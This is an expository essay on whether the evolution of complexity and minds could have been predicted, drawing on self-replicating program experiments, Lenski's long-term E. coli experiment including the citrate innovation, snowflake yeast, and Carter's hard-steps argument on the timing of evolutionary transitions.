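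He showed how with an imaginary machine, which Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, describes in an essay for Nautilus. The machine has a constructor, a copier and a tape that describes both. The constructor reads the tape and builds a new constructor and a new copier. The copier then duplicates the tape without acting on its instructions, and the offspring receives the duplicate. If someone adds the plans for a pump to the tape, the machine's offspring and every later generation will have a pump, although the machine itself has none. A copying error in those plans can change the pump without damaging the ability to reproduce.

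Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and cells turned out to use the same arrangement. DNA is the tape, one set of enzymes copies it, and structures called ribosomes build proteins from its instructions. His argument shows that complexity can increase through reproduction, but it gives no reason to expect an increase, because an error can also delete the plans for the pump, and deletion is an advantage if the pump is useless.

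Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer system in which programs could evolve. He wrote a short program that copied itself with random errors and let the copies compete for memory and processor time. The copies diversified into parasites on other programs and programs that lived in symbiosis, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), though Ray had specified neither.

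A later system called Avida gives extra running time to programs that carry out certain calculations. In 2003 the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how a complicated ability evolves. They chose the ability to compare two numbers digit by digit, which requires a program to combine many instructions correctly. Some populations evolved this ability when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, but none did when it was the only one rewarded.

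This result means that forecasting an ability requires knowing whether both the ability and the steps toward it would be useful. In Avida the experimenters knew this because they had set the rewards themselves, which is also why Avida can't show that complexity grows without help.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray's system and Avida both began with a replicator that a person had written. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began with about 131,000 programs, each made of 64 random characters. In the main experiments only 10 of the 256 possible characters were instructions, so nearly all the text was meaningless. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result and separated them again. A running program could overwrite itself or its partner, and nothing rewarded it for doing so.

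Replicators took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. They were rarely there from the start. When the team stopped the runs after only 128 rounds, replicators had taken over in 3 of 1,000 runs (0.3 per cent), compared with 22 per cent of runs in which the team had planted one at the start. Replicators also took over when the team switched off random mutation. The team concluded that replicators arose mainly because the programs kept rewriting one another.

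A follow-up has overturned part of that conclusion. The 2024 team could detect replicators only after they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a test for a single program, which checks whether its text survives several generations of copying next to random partners. They then counted how many programs they had to examine, on average, before they found the first replicator:

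| Where the programs came from | Programs examined |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
| Completely random text | 29 million |
| Random text in which half the characters are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful extra character among the instructions | 94,000 |

So replicators arise faster by chance than through interaction if the random text contains enough instructions. Interaction matters afterwards, because a replicator needs other programs to overwrite in order to spread. When Knierim and colleagues also limited how far programs could build long stretches of text from shorter copied pieces, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

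The programming language made an even bigger difference. In one version of a language called Forth, a single character can copy itself, and replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a replicator arise, even after billions of program runs. Replicators that the team wrote by hand in SUBLEQ did spread quickly, but the shortest they could write was 60 characters long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. If a replicator needed 25 particular characters in a row, a random string of that length would match it about once in 10^60 attempts. This is only a rough guide to the difficulty, because many variants would probably work too.

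A forecaster could therefore use the length of the shortest possible replicator as a clue before running a simulation, although the team doubts that it is the only factor. The SUBLEQ result also weakens Agüera y Arcas's bolder suggestion, in Nautilus, that life arises wherever there is computation, a source of noise and enough time. SUBLEQ can express any computation, so the suggestion holds only if "enough time" may be longer than anyone could wait.

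After a takeover, the programs often kept changing. On a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s, the first replicators copied themselves two characters at a time, and later ones that copied whole blocks of memory usually replaced them. Agüera y Arcas says that a replicator in the original system needs only a few instructions, yet the evolved programs often filled most of their 64 characters with nested loops.

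But none of these systems, chemical or digital, has kept growing more complex the way life has. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe what happened in Tierra as limited, and list how much complexity such systems can produce among their open questions. The complexity measure they used for their own programs detects patterns that the frequencies of single characters can't explain, so it jumps when copies of one program fill the computer. That jump shows that copying has begun, but the program being copied may still be simple.

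Endless growth in complexity may still be possible outside biology. These experiments can't rule it out, because they lasted only hours or days and a program limited to 64 characters soon runs out of room. But they do show that nobody yet knows how to produce such growth. Without knowing what conditions it requires, it is hard to justify saying that the early Earth met them.

### Knowing every rule and still having to look

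The people who ran these programs didn't know whether replicators would appear until they looked, though they were in some ways better placed than any observer of the early Earth. They had written every rule, could inspect every character, and could repeat a run exactly by starting from the same text with the same list of random numbers.

In 1997, the philosopher Mark Bedau introduced the term "weak emergence" for properties that can be derived from a system's rules and starting conditions only by simulation. Which replicator takes over a particular run seems to qualify. The outcome can be derived because the computer receives no outside input and each step follows from the last. But even the ideal calculator would predict it by working through the same steps as the computer.

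The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to go through it step by step. The calendar is reducible. Its pattern of weekdays repeats every 400 years, so we can find the weekday of a date 500 years from now with a little arithmetic instead of counting the days. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so no such shortcut can work for all programs. His proof doesn't settle whether a given program has a shortcut, and the failure to find one is only moderate evidence that none exists.

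Irreducibility also applies to some questions about a system and not to others. Probably nobody can find out which program will copy itself first, and in which round, without running the system. But Knierim and colleagues could measure how rare replicators are by drawing random programs, without letting any of them interact. And if replicators took over in 400 of 1,000 runs, a trend observer can predict that they will take over in roughly 400 of the next 1,000. This forecast is good because it is based on many runs under the same conditions. The same method would have been no use before the first run, and for the history of life, people have a record of only one run.

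Weak emergence therefore still allows some forecasting. Forecasters can't work everything out from the rules in advance, but they can draw on experience with similar systems. All real forecasters need such experience, though Huxley's "sufficient intelligence" did not.

### Why the record looks like an ascent

If replicators can shrink as easily as grow, why are the most complex living things today so much more complex than anything alive three billion years ago? In the 1990s, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave an explanation that requires no drive towards complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it had room to spread only towards greater complexity.

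Suppose, for example, that a thousand lineages start with the smallest number of parts that life allows. In every period each lineage has an even chance of gaining or losing a part, except that a lineage at the minimum stays there instead of losing one. After 100 periods the average lineage has gained seven or eight parts, and the most complex has probably gained more than 30, but the minimum is still the most common number. The real record looks similar, with a few very complex organisms and an enormous number of bacteria.

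On Gould's account, an observer of the first cells could have predicted that life's maximum complexity would increase, knowing only that life started near the minimum and that it varied. The observer could not have predicted from this how complex a typical organism would be or what the extra parts would do. A lineage could gain 30 parts without any of them being a nerve cell. The account can be tested on lineages that start far above the minimum, which should become simpler about as often as they become more complex. If they mostly become more complex, something besides random spread is at work.

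The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed in 2010 that variation and heredity are enough to produce "a tendency for diversity and complexity to increase" (quoted in *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness*, 2026). In a worm with 20 identical segments, for example, mutations that affect only one segment will make the segments differ, and further mutations are much more likely to add differences than to make all 20 alike again. If complexity is the number of different kinds of parts, it rises even without selection. Unlike Gould's argument, this one doesn't depend on complexity having a minimum.

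McShea and Brandon's principle depends on a very thin notion of complexity. A worm whose segments have each gone wrong in a different way counts as more complex than its healthy ancestor. McShea and Brandon also accept that selection can oppose the tendency, and in the 1967 experiment selection overwhelmed it. A forecaster who accepts their principle must still estimate how strong selection will be and in which direction it will act. The principle also gives no reason to expect parts that work together, which an eye or a brain requires.

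Wong, Hazen and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, put function at the centre instead. They use a quantity called functional information, which measures how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to do a job well:

*I* = −log₂ *F*

Here *F* is the fraction of all possible arrangements that do the job at least as well as the one in question, and functional information is measured in bits. A bicycle lock with three dials has 1,000 settings. If only one opens it, *F* is 1/1,000 and the functional information is about 10 bits. If the lock is so worn that eight settings open it, *F* is 1/125 and the functional information is about 7 bits. The same calculation applies to molecules. Higgs estimates that between one in 10^12 and one in 10^13 random RNAs can do the work of certain known RNA enzymes, which is about 40 to 43 bits.

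Wong and colleagues propose a law of nature under which functional information increases in any system where selection for some function acts on many different arrangements. They intend the law to cover physical systems and human symbols as well as living things. If they are right, the growth of life is one case of a much more general pattern.

However, the law may be true mainly because of how it defines its terms. Selection for a function improves that function if suitable variants exist. As performance improves, the fraction of arrangements that do at least as well can't grow, so functional information can't fall unless the set of possible arrangements changes. The law can therefore hold while a replicator becomes simpler in the ordinary sense. Judged by how fast it copied in the tube, the shrinking virus gained functional information even as it lost most of its length and the ability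 to infect anything.

*F* is also hard to calculate in practice, because it requires counting all the possible arrangements and the ones that work. This is feasible for a lock and barely feasible for a short RNA, but nobody knows how to do it for a worm. Higgs notes that it is hard even to define information precisely in a way that is relevant to biological function. The value of *F* also depends on which function one chooses, and an organism has many.

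The choice of function matters most for anyone trying to predict minds. An observer of the first bacteria who accepted the law could have predicted that they would get better at whatever selection favoured. To predict intelligence, the observer would also have had to know that selection would one day favour large brains in some lineages, and that the benefits of each step towards them would outweigh the drawbacks.

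## Lenski's bacteria and whether evolution would repeat itself

The history of life has run only once. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about fossils roughly 500 million years old from the Burgess Shale in Canada, Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding that history like a tape and letting it play again. He doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens" would evolve a second time, even in a million replays, and regretted that nobody could do the experiment. Biologists have since rerun small pieces of evolution in the laboratory. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveys 51 studies that let researchers compare such reruns.

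Gould used one name for two different experiments, as the philosopher John Beatty later pointed out. In one, every replay starts from exactly the same state, and only the chance events that follow differ. In the other, some small detail differs at the start. Histories with an identical start can diverge only if nature contains real chance, and then even the ideal calculator could give only odds. If histories diverge only because they started slightly differently, the ideal calculator can still predict them, but a real observer would need to know the starting state in more detail than anyone could obtain.

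In practice the two experiments can't be separated, because no one can put every molecule back where it was. Experimenters can still count how often runs that looked alike at the start also end alike, and a forecaster can use that count without knowing which kind of divergence occurred.

### Twelve flasks

In 1988, before his work with Avida, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. They differed only in a harmless marker that distinguishes six from the other six. Each population lives in a flask of dilute salts with a little glucose. Every day someone moves a hundredth of the culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, and use up the glucose. Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample. The frozen cells stay alive, so the team can make bacteria compete with their own ancestors or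 restart a population from an earlier date. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* puts the experiment's length at more than 70,000 generations.

All twelve populations evolved faster growth and larger cells. They accumulated mutations in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same letter of the DNA. Someone who had studied one population could have made a good guess about growth, cell size and which genes would change in the others, but not about the exact mutations.

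The most precise forecast concerns fitness, which the team measures by letting evolved bacteria compete with a reference strain and dividing one growth rate by the other. A fitness of 1.5 means that the evolved bacteria grow 50 per cent faster than their ancestor. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the average fitness over 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give both, with *w* for fitness and *t* for the number of generations:

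Hyperbola: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)

Power law: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

Both curves rise steeply and then flatten. The hyperbola can never pass 1.70, whereas the power law keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The power law gives a fitness of 1.46 after 10,000 generations, 1.72 after 60,000 and about 2.25 after a million. When the team used only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately and the hyperbola's predictions were consistently too low.

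Lenski and colleagues then extended the comparison to generation 60,000, with more than 1,100 new competitions. They had fitted both curves to data up to generation 50,000, so only the last 10,000 generations tested them as forecasts. The hyperbola predicted a fitness gain of 0.5 per cent over those generations, and the power law predicted 1.7 per cent. The bacteria gained 2.7 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the power law's about one time in 12, but one as large as the hyperbola's only about one time in 500.

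A trend observer could have made this forecast without knowing why progress slows, much as AI developers extrapolate the scaling laws of language models. The team's explanation is that good mutations help less in bacteria that are already fit, and that lineages with different good mutations compete with one another. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing curve alone is hardly enough to distinguish between competing explanations, so the success of the forecast is weak evidence for this one. Beyond Lenski's experiment, Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito (2018) found in *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* that a related power law correctly predicts how several species adapt.

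The curve describes an average, and individual populations typically differ from it and from each other by several per cent. It predicts how much fitter the bacteria will become, but not what they will do differently. The curve held in the 2015 test, but the test covered only the nine of the twelve populations in which nothing very new had happened. Of the other three, two no longer formed colonies that could be counted reliably, and one had begun to use a new food, which made the usual competitions meaningless.

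### The flask that turned cloudy

The liquid in the flasks has always contained citrate to help the bacteria obtain iron, and there is far more of it than glucose. But *E. coli* can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this to distinguish the species from its relatives. Before Lenski's experiment, they had reported only one spontaneous mutant that could do so.

For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations used the citrate. Soon after generation 33,000, one flask turned cloudy with bacteria. Frozen samples showed that weak citrate users had appeared by generation 31,500, when they made up about 0.5 per cent of the population. They rose to 19 per cent by generation 32,500 and fell back to about 1 per cent at generation 33,000. Further mutations then made them much better at using citrate, and the population grew several times larger. Someone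 extrapolating from the earlier percentages might well have predicted that the citrate users would disappear.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two reasons for the delay. The change might have needed an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, or it might have needed an earlier mutation that had prepared the way in this one flask. An ordinary single mutation was unlikely to be the full explanation, because each population had already undergone billions of mutations. That was far more than the number of possible single-letter changes in its DNA, so nearly all of those changes had occurred many times.

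The frozen samples made it possible to decide between the two. If a rare mutation was enough, bacteria from any date should have the same small chance of evolving the ability again. If the population had to be prepared, bacteria from later dates should do better. The team reran evolution in three ways, and Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, a dissertation that reprints the paper, gives the counts for each starting date:

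| Rerun | Started before generation 20,000 | Started at generation 20,000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers, as in the original experiment, for about 3,700 generations | 0 of 12 populations | 4 of 60 populations |
| Plates with citrate as the only food, for 59 days | 0 of 40 plates | 5 of 300 plates |
| The same with many more cells, for 45 days | 0 of 800 cultures | 8 of 2,000 cultures |

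All 17 successes came from later bacteria. The largest rerun is not convincing by itself, because chance would produce a pattern as strong about one time in twelve. But if the rare-mutation hypothesis were true, all three reruns together would produce a pattern this strong less than one time in 10,000. At least one enabling mutation had therefore arisen by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before anyone could see an effect.

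Even bacteria with the enabling mutation rarely evolved the ability to use citrate. In further tests, they produced roughly one citrate user in 1.5 trillion cell divisions, whereas a typical change to a single DNA letter occurs about once in two billion. The estimate is rough because it comes from only two mutants, but it shows how uncertain the outcome remained after the enabling mutation. Someone who had known about that mutation at generation 20,000 could have said that this population was the most likely to evolve citrate use, but would have had no good reason to expect it within the next 10,000 generations.

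Later work identified much of the mechanism. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but keeps that gene switched off when there is oxygen. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) traced the new ability to a duplication that put a copy of the gene next to a switch that works in air. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, bacteria that researchers built with this change and one other could use citrate fully. Yet the population apparently could not have evolved the ability through these two changes without earlier mutations.

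*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) helps to explain why. In the original strain, the ability to use citrate was slightly useful, but other bacteria were gaining much larger advantages from better use of glucose and would have outcompeted any citrate user. Some of the mutations that improved glucose use then made the ability harmful. Between generations 10,000 and 29,000, further mutations made it slightly useful again. By then, big improvements in glucose use had become scarce, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve. A forecaster who measured the value of citrate use at one date would have been wrong about its value at another.

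Reruns can also correct a forecast based on present performance. In another of Lenski's flasks, two lineages competed early on, and the one that later died out was fitter at the time. Blount and colleagues describe reruns from frozen samples in which the eventual winners tended to prevail because they were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. Someone who had repeatedly let both lineages evolve could have had good reason to predict the winner, even though a comparison of growth rates would have favored the other lineage.

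### Was citrate use rare only because of the conditions?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, doubted that citrate use was a rare innovation. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as the only food, or with citrate and just enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth. When they added the extra food, they transferred the bacteria once a week instead of once a day. They obtained 46 independent citrate users. The first steps took as few as 12 generations, and improved versions appeared within 100. Lenski's ancestral strain also acquired the ability in 63 days, at the same low citrate concentration as in his flasks.

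Van Hofwegen and colleagues sequenced the DNA of four citrate users and found mutations of the same class as those in Lenski's flask. Bacteria whose transport gene the team had deleted never acquired the ability to use citrate. They concluded that the rarity of this ability was "an artifact of the experimental conditions and not a unique evolutionary event". They even argued that Lenski's experiment refutes Gould, because the other eleven populations had changed genetically in such similar ways.

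In their 2018 review, Blount, Lenski and Losos acknowledge that a recent study, apparently this one, had found more citrate users, but reply that isolating them took "prolonged, intense, and focused selection". Selection is the important difference between the experiments. The earliest citrate users in Lenski's flask hardly grew on citrate for many hours after the glucose ran out, and the next day's transfer discarded 99 per cent of the culture. Bacteria with a week between transfers had days in which even weak growth on citrate would help them.

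Van Hofwegen and colleagues therefore showed that *E. coli* can readily evolve the ability in a suitable environment, without 20,000 generations of preparation. They didn't show that it was likely under Lenski's conditions, where 11 of 12 populations still lacked it after 65,000 generations. The similarity of those populations doesn't refute Gould either, because in the reruns, the chance of evolving citrate use depended on a population's past. In 1988 a well-informed microbiologist could have said that citrate use might evolve, since a citrate-using mutant was already on record and the flasks contained citrate, but nobody could have predicted which population would evolve it or when.

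### Snowflake yeast

In the laboratory, becoming multicellular has proved far easier to repeat than eating a new food, though it sounds like a much bigger change. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues reported an experiment with brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Each day they let the liquid stand for a while and kept only the yeast that sank to the bottom, which favored clusters because they sink faster than single cells. Within two months, snowflake-shaped clusters had taken over every population. They formed because new cells stayed attached to their parents after dividing, and disabling a single gene is enough to cause that.

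Ratcliff's group has continued the experiment for years, selecting daily for larger clusters. In 2023 it reported that after 600 rounds, populations living without oxygen had evolved clusters about 20,000 times larger, big enough to see with the naked eye. Populations that used scarce oxygen stayed microscopic. In 2025 Kai Tong, Ratcliff and colleagues reported that yeast in ten populations had doubled its whole set of chromosomes within the first 50 days and kept the extra set for the next 950. The doubling made the cells bigger, which made the clusters bigger. Like the clusters, it recurred because a common kind of accident gave an immediate advantage.

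The yeast's distant ancestors were multicellular fungi, so clustering may draw on old abilities, and the experimenters chose a form of selection that favored it. But *E. coli* also started with an advantage, a transport gene that needed only a new switch. The two cases differ in how easily the useful mutation arose and how soon it helped. Many different mutations can disable the gene whose loss makes yeast cluster, and the clusters sank faster as soon as they formed. In Lenski's flasks, the right duplication was very rare and gave its first carriers almost no advantage. When Van Hofwegen's team used conditions that favored even weak citrate use, that ability also evolved repeatedly.

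A forecaster should therefore judge whether a novelty will recur by how many ordinary mutations lead to it and, as in Avida, whether each step is immediately useful in the existing conditions, rather than by how impressive the result looks.

In the wider survey by Blount and colleagues, too, populations in the same conditions usually reach similar fitness, while their traits and especially their genes differ more. Even populations that start out quite different can reach similar fitness. When researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations and gave them maltose instead of glucose, some did much better than others at first, but within 1,000 generations they were nearly equal. There are exceptions, such as five populations of algae that responded to extra carbon dioxide in two starkly different ways. The survey also found that selection is less able to produce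 the same result in populations that have been evolving apart for longer. This is a reason for caution in extending these results to the history of life, whose lineages have had far longer to diverge than laboratory bacteria.

Evolution can be predictable even when it depends on the past. If a mutation is useful only after an earlier one, but the earlier one nearly always occurs, the later one can still be predictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that starving bacteria evolved the same adaptations again and again, and that many of these depended on earlier ones. In other cases, the past limits what can evolve next. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, found that *E. coli*'s history limited how far it diversified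 in a non-uniform environment. Gould was right that history matters, but researchers have to measure case by case whether it makes a particular outcome unlikely.

### Can anyone list new functions in advance?

The forecasts so far concern outcomes that someone could describe beforehand, such as faster growth or the use of citrate. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that for evolution in general no such description is available. Theirs is a fuller case for the claim, mentioned earlier, that nobody could deduce the course of evolution even in principle. It runs roughly as follows:

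1. To predict how a system will change, physicists first lay out all the states it could be in, such as every possible position and speed of a planet. Then they write equations for how it moves among them.
2. For evolution, the variables that matter are functions, meaning what a part does to keep the whole organism going, because selection favours organisms whose parts work.
3. Any part also has countless side effects, and any of these might become useful in some new environment.
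4. No procedure can list all those possible uses, or all the environments.
5. So nobody can lay out the possible states of evolving life in advance, and no law of the physical kind determines its course.

Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that lets a fish stay at one depth without swimming. On their account, it began as a lung. Water got into the lungs of some fish, and adjusting the mixture of air and water controlled how well the fish floated. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium might evolve to live only in them, although selection had not favoured the bladder for that reason. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder "enables" the worm, because it makes the worm's evolution possible without causing it. They challenge readers to name every feature of the human body that could find a new use in the next three million years, but nobody could do this or know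 when the list was complete.

Longo and colleagues are right about the complete list, but a forecaster can put useful items on a list without finishing it, as their own examples show. An engineer who had never seen a fish could work out that a body denser than water sinks unless it uses energy to stay up, and that something light inside it would solve the problem. Submarines use tanks of air and water, and sharks, which have no swim bladder, get lift from large oily livers. They also discuss the ear bones, which evolved from jaw bones, and the whip-like tails that some bacteria use to swim. Hearing and swimming also solve physical problems that many creatures face. The hard part was foreseeing which old organ would do the new job, such as jaw bones being used for hearing.

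Longo and colleagues concede the "stunning similarity" between the eyes of octopuses and those of vertebrates, which evolved separately. They take it to show that evolution isn't purely random. The similarity also shows that someone who understood light could have listed "an organ that forms images" before either eye existed. Their argument is much stronger for functions that depend on earlier products of evolution, such as living in a swim bladder, which nobody could have described before swim bladders existed.

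The ideal calculator needs only the particles, so an incomplete list of functions would not stop it. The argument does limit what real observers can predict, but more for some functions than for others. Intelligence seems to be one of the easier functions to foresee, like floating and seeing, because any animal that moves about can gain from reaching its goals in changing conditions. A forecaster could therefore have put it on the list early, but could not have told from the list how often evolution reaches it or how long that takes.

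## The timing of the main steps from first life to humans

Life took about four billion years to produce humans, and the Earth may stay fit for complex life for only about another billion. Researchers have tried to use these and other dates to work out whether minds were likely to appear here in time.

### A sample without failures

Suppose that a million planets start out like the early Earth, and that creatures able to study their planet's past eventually evolve on ten of them. All of these creatures will find a history in which every necessary step succeeded. The same would be true if they evolved on 900,000 of the planets. Because of this observer selection effect, we can't tell from the appearance of minds on Earth which case we are in.

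The dates are more informative, because they are evidence that minds don't usually evolve quickly. But they don't rule out that minds usually take far longer than any planet has. If minds usually evolved within ten million years of a planet becoming habitable, most observers would find themselves on young planets, and humans don't. If minds usually needed a trillion years, the few observers who existed would still have evolved before their star made the planet uninhabitable, because nobody could have evolved afterwards.

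The same bias weakens the popular argument that life must start easily because it started early on Earth. If intelligence usually takes about four billion years to evolve after life begins, only planets where life began early will have observers, even if early starts are rare. For this reason, *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) found the early start consistent with life being rare. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allows for the bias and still gets odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions. That figure relies on a molecular-clock date of 4.2 billion years ago for the common ancestor of all life, and the odds fall to 3 to 1 if he instead uses microfossils 3.7 billion years old.

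Researchers also disagree about how to account for the bias in the calculation. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) compares two formulas. In one, life must begin before the present. In the other, which is Kipping's, life may begin at any time in a window that need not end now. The first step may well have been easy, but the later ones could still have been hard.

### Carter's coincidence

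In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared when the Earth was roughly five billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. The Sun's lifetime depends on how fast it burns hydrogen, and the time evolution needs depends on mutation and selection. Carter saw no connection between the two. One might have expected them to differ by a factor of a thousand or a million, in either direction. He considered three possibilities for the average time that intelligent observers would take to evolve under such conditions:

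1. It is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime. Humans should then have appeared on a much younger Earth, and Carter could think of no reason for a long delay.
2. It is about the same as the Sun's lifetime. This fits the dates, but only if two unrelated processes happen to take similar times.
3. It is much longer than the Sun's lifetime. Most planets then never have observers, and the rare ones that do tend to get them late.

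Carter chose the third and concluded that creatures like us are very rare in the universe. He got there by elimination, so his conclusion depends on his reasons for rejecting the other two. The second requires a coincidence, but it is possible. The first can be rejected only if nothing delayed evolution, and Carter, a physicist, treated that question about the Earth's history very briefly.

### The arithmetic of hard steps

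Carter suggested that evolution had to get through a few hard steps, changes that were necessary for observers to evolve but unlikely in the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares this to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Suppose that a step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in any billion years. Its chance of happening within *T* billion years is then about λ*T*, as long as that number is small. If *n* such steps must happen in a fixed order, the chance that all of them are finished by time *T* is approximately

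*P* = λ₁λ₂…λₙ*T*ⁿ/*n*!

Multiplying the chances of the separate steps gives the product of the λs times *T*ⁿ. This is divided by *n*!, the number of possible orders, because the steps must happen in one particular order. The chance therefore grows as *T* to the power *n*. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 32 times as likely to produce observers. Because the chance rises steeply with time, most planets that produce observers do so late in their habitable period.

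On those planets, the dates of the steps are spread like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, each with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). The last gap is the time left after observers appear.

This result does not depend on the λs. On planets where all the steps happen in time, a step's expected date is the same whether it would take 20 billion years on average or 20 trillion. The dates can therefore suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

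For the Earth, take 4.5 billion years elapsed and 1 billion left, so that *T* is 5.5. If the average gap equals the time left, 5.5/(*n* + 1) = 1 and *n* is 4.5. The best fit is thus four or five hard steps, with the arrival of humans as the last. A quicker way to get the same answer is to divide the time elapsed by the time left, which also shows how much depends on the future of the biosphere:

| Time left for complex life | Best-fitting number of hard steps |
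|---|---|
| 5 billion years | 0.9 |
| 1.9 billion years | 2.4 |
| 1.3 billion years | 3.5 |
| 1 billion years | 4.5 |
| 0.8 billion years | 5.6 |

Carter originally assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for about five billion more years, until the Sun runs short of hydrogen, and so proposed only one or two hard steps. Later models suggested that the brightening Sun would make the Earth uninhabitable much sooner. Mills and colleagues give a range of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years until the end of the biosphere, or at least of most land plants. In 2007 Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight steps, with six as perhaps the best fit. These were the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, complex cells, sex, animals and humans.

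One planet's history can't fix the number of hard steps precisely. If there was only one, it was equally likely to happen at any time in the 5.5-billion-year window, so it had an 18 per cent chance of falling in the last billion years. If there were twelve, there was still a 9 per cent chance that the last would happen with a billion years or more left. Neither probability is low enough to rule out one step or twelve. The calculation also assumes that hard steps exist, so a best fit of four or five is not evidence that there were any.

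### Do the dates of the earlier steps fit?

The model predicts when the earlier hard steps should have happened, as well as when humans should have arrived. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of candidate steps and took the five most popular: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues reject the model but concede that this regularity makes it more plausible.

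The even spacing of the five candidate steps is weaker support for the hard steps model than it looks. Watson (2025) defends a modified version of Carter's model in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, and requires candidates to be well spaced through the Earth's history. If researchers choose candidates partly for their spacing, the spacing can't count as evidence. The model also predicts gaps that are equal only on average. If five points fall at random in 5.5 billion years, the longest of the six gaps averages 2.2 billion years and the shortest about 150 million. The five candidates are more evenly spaced than hard steps should usually be.

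Very irregular dates would not refute the model either. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends the model to include disasters that could undo a step. If asteroid impacts kept wiping out fragile early life, for example, observers would evolve mainly on planets where life happened to get through the vulnerable stages between impacts. Those observers would find that several hard steps in their past had happened in quick succession. Evolutionary dead ends can have a similar effect, because a lineage has to take the necessary step before it gets stuck.

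### How improbable could the steps have been?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues estimated how long four steps would take on average: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human-like intelligence. They chose these steps themselves rather than estimating the number of hard steps. In one of their main calculations, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, the first three steps happened 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence arrived roughly now. The planet would remain habitable for another billion years.

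They began with a prior, which set how credible each average waiting time was before they looked at the dates. Since nobody knows even the rough size of these times, they gave equal weight to every tenfold range, so an average between 1 and 10 billion years was as credible as one between 10 and 100 billion. The longest average they allowed was ten billion billion years, and the shortest was about the time a bacterium needs to divide. They then calculated how well each combination of waiting times predicted the dates. To correct for the selection effect, they divided each result by the chance that all the steps would finish before the Earth became uninhabitable.

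The table shows how this changed the probability that intelligence had more than a 1 per cent chance of appearing on Earth in time. The last column gives the probability that that chance was below one in 10²⁴, roughly one divided by the number of stars in the observable universe.

| Steps included | Chance above 1%, before the dates | Chance above 1%, after the dates | Chance below 1 in 10²⁴, after the dates |
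|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 32% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 70% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 89% |

If intelligence elsewhere needs similar steps, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude, it is exceptionally rare, and humans may be alone in the observable universe.

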